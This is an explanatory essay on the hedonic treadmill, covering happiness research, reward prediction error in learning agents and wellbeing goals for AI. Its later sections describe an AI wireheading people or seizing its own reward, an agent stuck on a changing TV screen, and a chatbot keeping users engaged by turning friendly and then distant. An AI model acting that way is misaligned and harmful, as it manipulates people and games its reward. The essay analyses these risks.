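# The hedonic treadmill in arguments about reward, wellbeing targets and life after AGI

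## What the hedonic treadmill is and how well the evidence supports it

The hedonic treadmill is the claim that changes in people's circumstances affect their happiness only temporarily. A pay rise makes them happier, or a serious injury makes them less happy, but they get used to it and end up about as happy as before. The psychologists Brickman and Campbell named the idea in *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society* (1971), and some version of it dominated research on happiness for about thirty years. Studies that follow the same people over many years have since shown that the claim is too strong. People do adapt, sometimes almost completely, but some changes raise or lower their satisfaction with life for many years.

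Writers on artificial intelligence have used the hedonic treadmill in arguments about why rewards lose their force in learning agents, what could go wrong if people told an AI to make them happy, and whether the abundance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might bring would make life better. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the work people do. Some of these arguments depend on the strong claim and some on only a weak one, so it matters which of the two the evidence supports.

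### What the terms mean

*Hedonic Adaptation*, a 1999 handbook chapter by Frederick and Loewenstein, uses the term for processes that weaken the long-term emotional effect of good or bad circumstances, without specifying how much of the effect disappears. The hedonic treadmill is the strong claim that all of it does, so better circumstances bring no lasting gain in happiness. The set point is the level of happiness to which a person tends to return. Someone can accept hedonic adaptation and reject the treadmill, because people might get used to most of an improvement but remain somewhat happier than before.

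"Happiness" also covers both life satisfaction, which is a person's overall judgment of how their life is going, and how they feel at the moment. One can change without the other, and much of the later evidence depends on this distinction.

A graph of happiness against income can flatten for reasons that have nothing to do with getting used to things. Diminishing marginal utility means that each further unit of a good adds less than the one before: an extra $10,000 a year matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. Time plays no part in it. If a rich person's income jumps and then stays put, diminishing marginal utility predicts a small boost that lasts, while adaptation predicts a boost, perhaps a large one, that shrinks. Comparison with others is different again. A person's income can stay fixed for a decade and satisfaction can still fall because the neighbours got richer. If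 comparison does all the work, anyone who pulls ahead of the others keeps the gain, but raising everybody's income together helps nobody. (The reward prediction error of a learning agent also shrinks with familiarity, but it measures surprise, which is another matter.)

Adaptation can work in more than one way. Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. On arrival, the prisoner is so miserable that a nine-foot cell would hardly seem better. Later the small cell feels normal, and the extra two feet become worth striving for. The prisoner's neutral point has shifted, and sensitivity to differences has grown. With desensitisation, the prisoner instead grows numb, suffers less and stops caring about either cell. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* (Klausen, Emiliussen and colleagues, 2022) discusses a third possibility, the old worry that people "relabel"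 an unchanged feeling, so that what they once called a good day they now call an ordinary one. A survey answer alone cannot rule this out.

### From colour vision to the good society

Edwards (2018) recounts in *Harry Helson’s Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics* that the psychologist Harry Helson developed the theory behind the treadmill to explain colour vision. Its central quantity is the adaptation level, a standard built from past experience against which a person judges present experience. Helson modelled it as a weighted geometric mean of past stimuli. A moderate weight feels heavy to someone who has only ever lifted light objects, but light after they have spent some time lifting heavier ones.

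Brickman and Campbell assumed that the same laws govern money, prestige and pleasures in general. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (Luhmann and Intelisano, 2018) gives the fullest account of their argument. People feel pleasure when events exceed their adaptation level and displeasure when events fall short of it. Those events then shift the adaptation level, so the feeling fades and the person drifts back to neutral. Lasting happiness would require an endless supply of new and better stimuli, which is why the process is called a treadmill.

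Brickman and Campbell's original treadmill theory combined adaptation with comparison, though the two call for different remedies. In their theory, a person judges a salary against past salaries, how the rest of life is going, and what similar people earn. They thought the last comparison was especially powerful.

They concluded that pleasure is "by its very nature transient" and that the only way off the treadmill is to give up evaluative judgments altogether. Since a low adaptation level makes almost everything feel good, they reasoned that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood". Their view implies that policies to raise a population's happiness must fail, because people will adapt to whatever the policies achieve. Luhmann and Intelisano note that the Easterlin paradox, the finding that national happiness stayed flat while incomes rose, seemed to support this.

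The theory depends heavily on the premise that people get used to wealth or friendship as they get used to bright light. Klausen and colleagues object that adapting to a hard life involves judgment, coping strategies and support from other people, none of which is like the eye's adjustment to light. In *Is Happiness Relative?* (1991), the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven argued that standards of comparison adjust but innate needs do not, and that happiness depends partly on whether people meet those needs. If he is right, the theory might describe people's response to a second car quite well but their response to chronic loneliness badly.

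### Full and partial adaptation in numbers

To illustrate with invented numbers, let *x* be the quality of a person's circumstances and *a* the adaptation level, and let happiness be *x* − *a*, with zero as neutral. Both start at 5. Then *x* jumps to 9 and stays there, which raises happiness from 0 to 4. Each year *a* closes half the remaining gap, rising to 7, then 8, then 8.5, so happiness falls to 2, then 1, then 0.5, and continues towards zero.

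If a quarter of the gain is immune to adaptation, one point of the original four is permanent and only the other three shrink by half each year.

| Gain in happiness | At the change | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full adaptation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A quarter immune | 4 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 1.375 | 1 |

After one year the two rows are so close that a small survey with noisy answers could easily miss the difference. Over forty years, though, the yearly gains add up to about 8 points under full adaptation and about 46 if a quarter of the gain never fades. Whether people adapt completely or only mostly therefore matters a great deal when judging whether improving someone's circumstances is worth the effort.

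The updating rule is a standard one, and Frederick and Loewenstein apply it, with its parameter also set to one half, to a week of encyclopedia sales. A salesperson used to selling three sets a day sells five on Tuesday and is pleased (+2). After sales of twelve on Wednesday, selling five again on Friday feels like a bad day (−1). One of the rule's known faults is that it gives recent events the most weight, yet Russian émigrés who lost their wealth in the 1917 revolution seem to have gone on comparing their lives with their former wealth for decades.

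Frederick and Loewenstein also add a constant to the formula for experiences that are pleasant whatever came before, such as eating an average pizza. The immune quarter works like an increase in that constant. We would need data to know whether real changes in life have such an immune part and, if so, how large it is.

### The 1978 study of lottery winners and accident victims

The first well-known test was *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), in which Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 major lottery winners, 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. Participants rated how happy they had been in the past (for winners and victims, before the event), how happy they were now and how happy they expected to be. They also rated how much they enjoyed everyday pleasures such as eating breakfast or hearing a joke. These are the mean ratings, on a scale from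 0 to 5.

| Group | Past happiness | Present happiness | Expected happiness | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners (22) | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| Controls (22) | 3.32 | 3.82 | 4.14 | 3.82 |
| Accident victims (29) | 4.41 | 2.96 | 4.32 | 3.48 |

The winners' present happiness was not significantly higher than the controls', and they took significantly less pleasure in everyday things. Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman explained this by contrast, because ordinary pleasures seem smaller when compared with winning, and by habituation, because the new pleasures that money buys wear off. The accident victims also showed a contrast effect. They idealised their past, which did not make them happier in the present. A second study indicated that the results were not due to differences between people who buy lottery tickets and people who don't, or to interviews that drew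 attention to the lottery.

In the popular retelling, all three groups were about equally happy. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB*, a 2026 review chapter by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, traces this version partly to an influential 1984 article by Ed Diener, which said, "Lottery winners are no happier, and quadriplegics no less happy, than normal controls." The table contradicts the second half of that sentence. The accident victims scored 0.86 points lower than the controls, a statistically significant difference. The original paper described them as happier than one "might have expected" because their average was above the midpoint of the scale. This compares them with outsiders' expectations and does not show that they had returned to their earlier level of happiness. Veenhoven had already checked the claim in *Is Happiness Relative?* (1989) and found it untrue.

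The result for winners is also weak because the sample was small. With 22 people in each group, a study will more often than not miss a true difference of half a standard deviation, so "not significantly happier" is compatible with a real and fairly large gain. Many people refused to take part, and those who agreed may have differed from those who refused. Above all, nobody measured the participants' happiness before the win or the accident, so the study cannot show that they returned to an earlier level. The ratings of past happiness are memories, and the researchers thought that the accident victims' memories were rosy.

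### Five revisions

In 2006, Diener, Lucas and Scollon helped correct the record in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*. They went back to the 1978 data and calculated that the accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations below the controls, which most psychologists would call a large effect. They still considered adaptation an important process, but proposed five changes to the theory, drawing heavily on panel studies.

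The level people return to is not neutral. In about three quarters of the samples Diener reviewed in the 1990s, people reported more pleasant than unpleasant emotion, and in the World Values Survey 80% of respondents called themselves very or quite happy. This contradicts Brickman and Campbell's claim that everyone returns to neutrality, but it doesn't contradict the treadmill itself, because people could also adapt back to a positive level.

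The level also differs from person to person, partly for inborn reasons. Among twins raised apart, identical twins are far more alike in wellbeing than fraternal twins. Personality also predicts wellbeing better than any single demographic factor, and such factors typically correlate with wellbeing at less than 0.20. Luhmann and Intelisano point out that even identical twins differ in happiness, so genes may set a range within which circumstances still matter. The twin and personality findings therefore don't prove that people have a fixed set point, though some researchers took them as proof.

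A person also doesn't have a single set point. Diener and colleagues used the Victoria Quality of Life Panel Study, from Australia, to test how well people's earlier scores predicted their later ones. For positive emotion, the correlation fell from 0.37 across two years to 0.23 across eight. For life satisfaction, it fell from 0.61 to 0.43, while for negative emotion it held steady, at 0.44 and 0.48. Of the three, negative emotion therefore seems the most likely to have a set point. Satisfaction with work and with marriage also changed at different rates within the same person, and the two changes had a correlation of 0.48.

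The fourth revision, that long-term happiness can change, matters most because it directly contradicts the treadmill. In a representative German sample followed for 17 years, 24% of people had significantly different life satisfaction in the last five years than in the first five, and 9% had moved by about two standard deviations or more. Most people showed no significant change, which is why the set point remains a useful idea. In the same panel, life satisfaction rose briefly after marriage and then returned to its earlier level, on average. Widowed people took about eight years to recover almost fully. The effects of divorce and unemployment lasted longer. Richard Lucas, one of the three authors, also used two national panels to follow people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Their satisfaction dropped and recovered very little. For those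 certified as fully disabled, it settled 1.20 standard deviations below its earlier level.

Diener and colleagues also compare countries. Wealth and human rights predict a nation's average wellbeing, and the level of national wealth predicts it more consistently than recent changes in wealth do. If people adapted fully, recent changes would be the more consistent predictor. But nations differ in many other ways, so this evidence is suggestive but weaker than the panel data.

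The fifth point is that averages can hide large differences between people. In the marriage data, people varied almost as much in how much their happiness changed as in how happy they had been to begin with. Some stayed above their old level for years, others sank below it, and the two groups cancelled out in the average. People who had been less satisfied before marrying tended to gain more. These differences suggest that hedonic adaptation isn't an automatic process like the eye's adjustment to darkness, which should work in much the same way in everyone.

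### Partners, jobs, houses and lottery wins

Schimmack's chapter on Replication Index revises some of the 2006 picture. Marriage had been the best example of full adaptation, but many German couples live together for years before the wedding, so the "before" measurements often came from people who already had a partner. Zimmermann and Easterlin found in 2006 that satisfaction rose when single people moved in together, and that after the excitement of the wedding faded, it fell only to its level during cohabitation. In Schimmack's own analysis of the German panel, people who had a partner throughout eight years averaged 7.27 out of 10, people who had none averaged 6.70, and people who went from single to partnered averaged 7.30. Some of this half-point difference may exist because satisfied people find partners more easily, but the difference shows no sign of fading over time.

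Life satisfaction stays low while people are unemployed, contrary to what the treadmill predicts, and recovers once they find a job. Diener and colleagues had thought that some of the loss persisted even after people returned to work, but studies with better controls did not replicate this. For disability, Schimmack cautions that many people in Lucas's panels were old and in declining health, so their lack of recovery may be weak evidence about how a young person would adapt after an accident. Bogart found in 2014 that people born with a mobility disability were more satisfied with their lives than people who acquired one later, and that the number of years since onset mattered less. If people simply adapted over time, those years should matter more.

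The best evidence for the treadmill is a randomised experiment on housing. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2018) studied extremely poor families in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay, some of whom received prefabricated houses to replace shacks made of cardboard and tin. Those families became more satisfied with their quality of life, but the whole gain disappeared within about 28 months. Their satisfaction with their housing rose and stayed up. If they had simply raised their standards for what a house should be, their satisfaction with their housing should have fallen back too. Schimmack suggests that people don't think about a decent house when they judge their lives as a whole, though they still value it when asked about it. On that reading, the question about quality of life misses part of a lasting benefit. It is also possible that the benefit to their lives overall did fade, and the experiment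 cannot show which interpretation is right.

Lotteries allow a cleaner test than most life events because chance picks the winners from among the players. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) used this randomness to study the long-run effects of wealth in Sweden. Unlike Brickman's team, they asked separately how happy people were and how satisfied they were with their lives "all in all". They also asked about finances, health, leisure, friends and home, and built an index of mental health from questions including ones on anxiety and sleep. *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a news item from the Swedish Institute for Social Research, reports that a large win makes people more content with their lives but not necessarily happier.

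The lasting rise in contentment is hard to reconcile with a treadmill for life satisfaction. The result is less decisive for feelings. "Not necessarily happier" means the researchers did not establish a gain in happiness, which is weaker than showing there was none. The retelling of the 1978 study went wrong by ignoring this difference.

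## Why rewards fade in learning agents

Psychologists model the adaptation level as a standard that moves part of the way towards each new experience. Programs that learn from experience use almost the same rule to work out what to expect, so they might seem to be on a treadmill too. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward over time. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020), a popular book about making AI do what people want, draws a parallel between such agents and human happiness.

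### Dopamine and prediction error

In *#92*, a podcast episode by Wiblin and Harris (2021), Christian describes how neuroscientists recorded a burst of activity in a monkey's dopamine neurons when it reached into a bin and found a piece of fruit. As the monkey kept finding fruit, the burst disappeared, although the monkey still wanted the fruit. Peter Dayan and colleagues at the Salk Institute recognised the pattern from temporal difference learning, a method in which a program learns from changes in its own predictions. For example, a forecaster who puts the chance of rain on Friday at 80% on Monday and 60% on Tuesday can learn from the change before Friday comes. On this account, dopamine signals the reward prediction error, which is the reward an agent gets plus the reward it then expects, minus the reward it expected before.

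According to SuperSummary's study guide to *The Alignment Problem*, Christian infers that a lot of dopamine means things are going better than expected, which feels good, but that the feeling passes as expectations catch up. The guide's summary of the relevant chapters does not use the term "hedonic treadmill", though the idea is clearly close to it.

The neuroscientists Starkweather and Uchida set out the simplest version of the learning rule in a textbook chapter. It changes the expected value by α × (reward − expected value), where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1. Suppose an action always gives a reward of 1, the agent's expected value starts at 0, and α is 0.5.

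| | 1st time | 2nd time | 3rd time | 4th time | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected beforehand | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Prediction error | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

The agent's surprise fades, but the reward stays the same and the agent keeps pursuing it. A fully trained agent still prefers the action with a reward of 1 to one with a reward of 0.8, even though neither surprises it any more. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, a post about AI that learns as brains do, treats this kind of learning as the source of desire, so that someone who tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant will want to do it again.

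The prediction errors halve each time, just as happiness did in the earlier example of full adaptation. That example defined happiness as the gap between circumstances and the adaptation level, whereas a learning agent uses the prediction error to update its predictions. The agent is on a hedonic treadmill only if its happiness consists of prediction errors, and the mathematics can't show whether it does, or whether the agent has any happiness at all.

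### Novelty bonuses

Some agents do receive a reward that shrinks as what they see becomes familiar. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind announced a program that could learn dozens of Atari games, some of them to a superhuman level, but it scored zero at Montezuma's Revenge. To earn any points in that game, a player must climb ladders, swing on a rope and dodge an enemy to reach a key. The program started by acting at random and never reached the key, so it had no reward to learn from. Christian tells Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind researchers borrowed the finding that babies prefer to look at things they haven't seen before. They gave the agent extra reward for unfamiliar images on the screen, and it could then play most of the game.

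A common formula for a novelty bonus is one divided by the square root of the number of visits. The bonus is 1 on the first visit to a room, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The room hasn't changed, but the agent has less and less reason to return. If the room also gives 0.2 ordinary points at every visit, the total falls from 1.2 to 0.3 by the hundredth visit and never drops below 0.2. This looks like partial adaptation, since the ordinary points never fade.

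A novelty bonus fades only if the agent can become familiar with what it sees. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley put a television screen in a maze that an agent was supposed to escape. When the screen came into view, the agent stopped and stayed there, because the pictures kept changing and the bonus never faded. Another approach from Berkeley trains a network to infer, from two successive frames of a game, which action the player took. This lets the novelty detector respond only to things the agent controls.

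In animals, a reward can become less effective with repetition. Reinforcement theory predicts that repeating a reward strengthens the behaviour that produces it, whereas habituation theory predicts that repeating a stimulus weakens the response to it. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* argues that accounting for this weakening gives a more accurate description of behaviour. An animal may therefore stop working for a food because the food has lost its appeal, which a prediction error of zero would not explain.

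### Does happiness follow prediction errors?

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tested the link to happiness directly. Twenty-six people in a brain scanner made 150 choices between a certain sum of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and rated their current happiness after every two or three choices. They started with £20 and ended with £28.51 on average, but their happiness went from 60 to 54 on a scale of 0 to 100, which was not a significant change. Yet prizes of no more than £3 were enough to make successive ratings differ by about 17 points.

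The researchers modelled happiness as a baseline plus three weighted sums: one of certain rewards, one of the expected values of the gambles people chose, and one of prediction errors. Recent choices counted most, and with the average forgetting factor of 0.61, a reward from five choices ago had 8% of the effect of a new one. All three weights were positive, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values. Getting nothing made people less happy if they might have won £2, but happier if they might have lost £2.

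The model explained about half of the variation in people's ratings. Two more laboratory experiments, with 22 and 21 people, and a smartphone game with 18,420 players showed the same pattern. The laboratory samples overlapped, since half the group of 22 and everyone in the group of 21 had also taken part in the scanner study. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a preregistered replication from 2021 that mostly confirmed the results.

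Rutledge and colleagues suggest that people who keep updating their expectations would adapt to lasting changes in how much reward they get, as the hedonic treadmill implies. They did not test this, and their equation alone doesn't produce a full treadmill, because guaranteed rewards raise happiness in it even though they involve no prediction error. Under the equation, a person who received a guaranteed £1 at every choice would stay above baseline by about 2.6 times the effect of a single payment for as long as the payments continued. A full treadmill requires the further assumption that people stop responding to payments they are used to.

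Later work also makes it less clear which prediction errors affect happiness. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. People needed to learn the probabilities to do well, and their happiness followed errors in predicting those probabilities rather than the reward prediction error. This would fit a mind that enjoys learning something useful more than it enjoys getting a larger reward than expected.

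Prediction errors could still partly explain hedonic adaptation. In *An Adaptive Motivation Approach to Understanding the ‘How’ and ‘Why’ of Wellbeing*, Rusk (2022) built a simple model in which prediction errors drive emotion, and it reproduced adaptation to changed circumstances. This shows that prediction errors are enough to produce adaptation in a model, but it doesn't show that they produce it in people. The gambling experiments measured feelings over minutes, while much of the evidence against the treadmill concerns life satisfaction over years.

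### Why a designer might build in dissatisfaction

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked what habituation and comparison might be good for. They treated the question as a design problem. A designer wants an agent to collect as much food as possible, but can train it on a different reward if that works better. They considered rewards of the form

*w*₁ × *r* + *w*₂ × (*r* − *Q*) + *w*₃ × (*r* − *ρ*)

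where *r* is the food reward, *Q* is what the agent had learned to expect from that action, and *ρ* is an aspiration level that the designer sets. The second term makes the agent habituate, and the third makes it compare what it gets with what it aspires to. They then searched for the weights that led to the most food.

The agents' environment was a seven-by-seven grid with walls, a few hazards and one food square worth 1 point per step. These are the average scores of the best agent of each type.

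| World | Food reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent lands on a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparing rewards with an aspiration level helps because it makes the agent explore. If the aspiration level is 0.95, an empty square gives a reward of −0.95, so the agent lowers its estimate of that square's value and tries one it hasn't visited. An agent rewarded only for food gets 0 on every empty square and wanders until it happens to find food.

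Both terms help when the food moves. In a smaller test world where rewards lost 1% of their value for each step of delay, the plain agent learned to value the food square at 100, since 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100. The comparison agent got only 0.05 per step there and valued it at 5, and the agent with both terms valued it at about 1.04. When the food disappeared, the plain agent was slow to unlearn its high estimate and stayed at the empty square, while the others soon left.

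Dubey and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the reward an agent receives stands for its happiness. On that assumption, the expectation-only agent's happiness gets a few early boosts and then levels off, which they liken to the hedonic treadmill. But in the two stable worlds that agent did little or no better than the plain one, so the simulations support comparison much more strongly than habituation. Expectations did help in a larger grid, where food was harder to reach. There the comparison-only agent began to avoid food because eating sent it back to squares it had come to undervalue, and adding expectations prevented this.

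Dissatisfaction doesn't always help an agent earn more. In a gambling task with ten almost equally good options, comparison agents earned no more than plain ones and, on the same assumption, were less happy. In another task, where payoffs drifted constantly, the agent that raised its aspiration level at every step earned the most, while its own reward kept falling.

*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, by the economists Rayo and Becker (2007), starts instead from the limits of the brain. The 2005 draft uses the example of a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit, who ranks the options by expected happiness. Happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and the gatherer can't tell two options apart if their expected happiness differs by too little.

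In an invented example, happiness runs from 0 to 1 and the smallest noticeable difference is 0.05. If the scale is spread evenly over harvests of 0 to 1,000 fruits, the gatherer can't distinguish harvests less than 50 fruits apart. If today's possible harvests lie between 90 and 110 fruits, a scale that covers only that range lets the gatherer notice a difference of one fruit. Evolution would therefore favour a scale that shifts with circumstances.

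In the model, the best scale is a single step. The gatherer is happy when the harvest is above a reference point and unhappy when it is below. Past harvests and other people's harvests help predict what is achievable, so both move the reference point. Habituation and comparison with others therefore come from the same mechanism, and happiness keeps returning to its long-term average. The single-step result depends on both limits. Without a smallest noticeable difference, any scale that rises with the harvest would rank the options correctly, and without a maximum and minimum, evolution could make the scale steeper.

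### Would an artificial agent be on a treadmill?

None of this implies that an AI would adapt as people do. Rayo and Becker's reason for a shifting scale mostly doesn't apply to a computer, which can store a reward with far more range and precision than they allow their gatherer. Designers can also encourage exploration without building in dissatisfaction. In one of Dubey and colleagues' stable gambling tasks, a standard algorithm that favours uncertain options scored 4,876, and the best comparison agent scored 4,796.

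An agent will habituate if its designers give it a reward that fades. Design matters even more in recent research on open-ended learning, which replaces the fixed reward function with agents that select their own goals. An agent that always chose the goal on which it expected the largest prediction errors would abandon each goal after mastering it, and so would resemble the hedonic treadmill much more closely than an agent with a fixed reward.

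A hedonic treadmill probably wouldn't restrain an AI by making more money or computing power pointless to it, because people on the treadmill keep pursuing more. The agent with the ever-rising aspiration level is a small example, since it kept pursuing higher payoffs even though its own reward was falling.

Diminishing marginal utility makes a gain smaller, but it doesn't make the gain fade. It also need not apply to an artificial agent. The agents on the grid got 1 point for their thousandth step on the food square, the same as for their first. Both points count against the argument that AGI would probably have a hedonic treadmill because diminishing marginal utility applies to every intelligent being and pulls happiness back to its baseline.

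Another part of the same argument is that production has diminishing returns, so each extra worker or machine eventually adds less output. This may well slow an AI down, whatever it wants, but it is a fact about the world, not about the AI's happiness. Even people who make the argument accept that the slowdown might come only after an AI had gone far beyond what is comfortable for humanity.

A learner needs to register some outcomes as better than others, but its average mood doesn't need to return to the same level. Someone whose mood used to vary between 4 and 6, and now varies between 7 and 9, can still tell a good day from a bad one. This weakens a more ambitious argument, which holds that any agent shaped by survival must have a treadmill. On this view, endless bliss would leave an agent with no reason to respond to danger or opportunity, and fully reaching its goals would leave it with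 no reason to act. Evolution shaped humans for survival, yet disability and finding a partner appear to change people's life satisfaction for years.

The argument applies even less directly to an AI trained for a particular task. Its designers can give it a goal it can finish, after which it stops. If AI systems came to copy themselves and compete for survival, selection might well favour the ones that never stopped pursuing resources, but they could do that with a reward that never faded.

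## Wireheading and happiness as a goal for AI

Wireheading means producing pleasure or reward directly, without the events that normally cause it. People often stop noticing the good things in their lives, though an AI's own reward need not fade. If every improvement wears off, an AI asked to make people happy might look for something that doesn't, such as an electrode in the brain.

"Wireheading" covers two different dangers. An AI might wirehead people because its goal is to make them happy, or it might take control of its own reward and neglect people. The hedonic treadmill is a claim about people, so it is relevant only to the first danger.

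### From happy people to electrodes

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI has the goal of making people feel as happy as possible.
2. Better circumstances make people feel happier only for a while.
3. Acting directly on the brain costs less and keeps working.
4. So the AI wireheads people.

In the student essay *Wireheading*, Taylor (2012) links the treadmill to wireheading, arguing that people get used to purchases and drugs but that an electrode might raise the set point itself. Taylor thinks the effects would probably be mostly good. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2025) treats wireheading as a danger. Its section on *Happiness* cites an estimate that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments of three seconds each. Directly raising happiness in each of those moments might look like the most straightforward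 way to make people happier.

That version of the argument doesn't include adaptation or depend on it. An AI that maximises felt happiness will choose whichever available action produces the most. If a good marriage raised someone's mood by one point for life and an electrode raised it by three, the AI would choose the electrode, even though the benefit of the marriage never faded. The hedonic treadmill only increases the electrode's advantage, because it makes the benefit of the marriage fade.

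### Do better circumstances stop helping?

Since people adapt only partly to many changes, an AI would have some lasting improvements to offer, such as helping people find partners or get out of unemployment. But most of the evidence for lasting gains, including the Swedish lottery study, concerns life satisfaction, while the AI in the argument maximises feelings. The claim that better circumstances help only for a while could therefore be false for life satisfaction and close to true for mood. Hendrycks mentions studies that prompt people by phone to record their current emotions, and these could help settle this if they ran for many years.

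Even if Brickman and Campbell were right that people adapt fully to improvements in their lives, an AI with the goal of making people happy would have alternatives to wireheading them. It could ration improvements so that they never ran out, or keep children mildly deprived so that they enjoy being adults. It would prefer electrodes to these methods only if people did not adapt to the stimulation as well.

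### Does brain stimulation keep working?

Taylor retells the best-known early experiments, in which Robert Heath of Tulane University put electrodes in the brains of 26 severely mentally ill patients in the early 1950s. Stimulating one area produced pleasure and relieved pain and anger. A depressed man with a remote control stimulated himself 1,500 times an hour until the researchers took the device away. Taylor writes that nobody had yet observed tolerance to wireheading. This is weak evidence, because the patients were few and very ill, and the essay relies on a popular book for the details.

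Doctors now use deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode delivers a steady current, to treat several illnesses. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) cites an analysis of 275 people with severe depression, about half of whom responded in the long term, though no regulator had approved the treatment for depression. *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation* (2024), a review, describes a group of eight patients, five of whom still benefited 11 years after surgery. Half the group took nearly seven years to reach a stable response, which looks more like slow recovery than adaptation.

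The benefit can also last in obsessive-compulsive disorder. *Long-term outcomes of nucleus accumbens/anterior limb of the internal capsule* (2026) reports on 30 patients followed for between 3 and 21 years. Of the 15 who had responded after one year, 14 were still responding at the last check. In tremor, however, *Habituation After Deep Brain Stimulation in Tremor Syndromes* (Peters and Tisch, 2021) reports that the benefit often wanes, sometimes within a few months, although worsening disease and other factors may explain part of the loss.

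So the effects of acting directly on the brain sometimes last and sometimes don't. These treatments also relieve symptoms, which is different from keeping a healthy person in constant pleasure. Some patients do become hypomanic (unusually elated and energetic), but doctors usually turn the voltage down, so these cases don't show whether the elation would have lasted.

Drugs are cheaper than surgery, but people can build up tolerance to them. According to the opponent-process theory of addiction, the brain responds to a drug's pleasant effect with an unpleasant one that grows with repeated use, so the pleasure weakens and withdrawal gets worse. This would put drug users on a hedonic treadmill too. However, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) cites evidence that some people with alcohol use disorder continue to enjoy drinking.

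Current technology therefore doesn't offer cheap and lasting pleasure for everyone. A much more capable AI might invent something that does, and nothing in the research rules this out.

### Wanting and liking

People may also crave electrode stimulation without enjoying it. In *Are wireheads happy?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Scott Alexander (2010) points out that people will do almost anything to get a wireheading device back, but that this only proves they want it. He gives everyday examples of the gap between wanting and enjoying. Eating one crisp makes him far keener to eat a second, though the second tastes no better, and he loved every minute of writing a novel but could never make himself sit down to do it.

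Neuroscientists have separated wanting from liking in experiments. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in parts of the brain involved in reward. The rats never chose to eat, yet when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. People with Parkinson's disease, who also lack dopamine, gave normal ratings of how much they liked sugar and milkshakes. Dopamine therefore seems to drive wanting rather than liking, which counts against Christian's suggestion that a lot of it feels good.

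People can even want something without noticing. In one experiment, cocaine users chose between a button that delivered salt water and one that delivered a very low dose of cocaine. They insisted that both were worthless, but they pressed the cocaine button more often. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes a milder case in which thirsty people saw happy faces too briefly to notice them. They then drank more and offered to pay more for the drink, although their mood ratings hadn't changed.

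An AI that judged happiness by what people pursue might stimulate the brain's wanting system, leaving everyone craving more stimulation without being any happier. To maximise felt happiness, an AI would have to target liking, which is harder. According to a passage Alexander quotes, the brain has several pathways for desire, but more pleasure requires several opioid sites to become active together.

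Alexander argues that people's choices may not show what they enjoy most. Someone who works overtime to buy an iPhone might enjoy time with family more but feel a stronger pull towards the phone. Economists often treat such a choice as proof that the person values the phone more. Alexander ends by asking whether governments, altruists and AIs should give people what they want or what they like.

One commenter objected that Alexander had used "utility" in two senses, for what people choose and for what is good for them, and Alexander accepted the criticism. Another said that happiness research seemed to support a life of long walks, meditation and few ambitious goals, and that they would rather have what they wanted instead. A third had read the same research, taken up the walks and given up on a grand career. They reported "constant bliss" along with a constant struggle against wanting other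 things.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

Hendrycks's textbook sets out three common views of what an AI should promote if it is to promote wellbeing. Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. A second view is that wellbeing consists of satisfying preferences, whether or not this brings pleasure. Objective goods theorists think that things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people even if they don't enjoy them. Critics call this last view elitist because it implies that not caring about art makes a person's life worse.

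A chatbot designed to promote wellbeing would behave differently under each account. One built on hedonism might entertain its users, while one built on objective goods would encourage them to learn and finish projects. The behavior of a chatbot built to satisfy preferences would depend heavily on which preferences count. If it relies on revealed preferences, meaning what people choose, it may treat time spent chatting as a sign of success. It could then keep users chatting by being friendly and then distant, so that they long for the friendliness to return.

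Choices can also reflect false beliefs, weak will or manipulation. Someone may buy a defective car believing it works, and a smoker who lights up may sincerely want to quit. Stated preferences, which are what people report when asked, avoid some of these problems, but people may give the answer that sounds respectable. Idealised preferences are those a person would have if suitably informed. They avoid false beliefs, but nobody knows exactly how to work them out, and a country music fan whose idealised preference was for opera might still be miserable listening to it.

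### Scoring how good an outcome is

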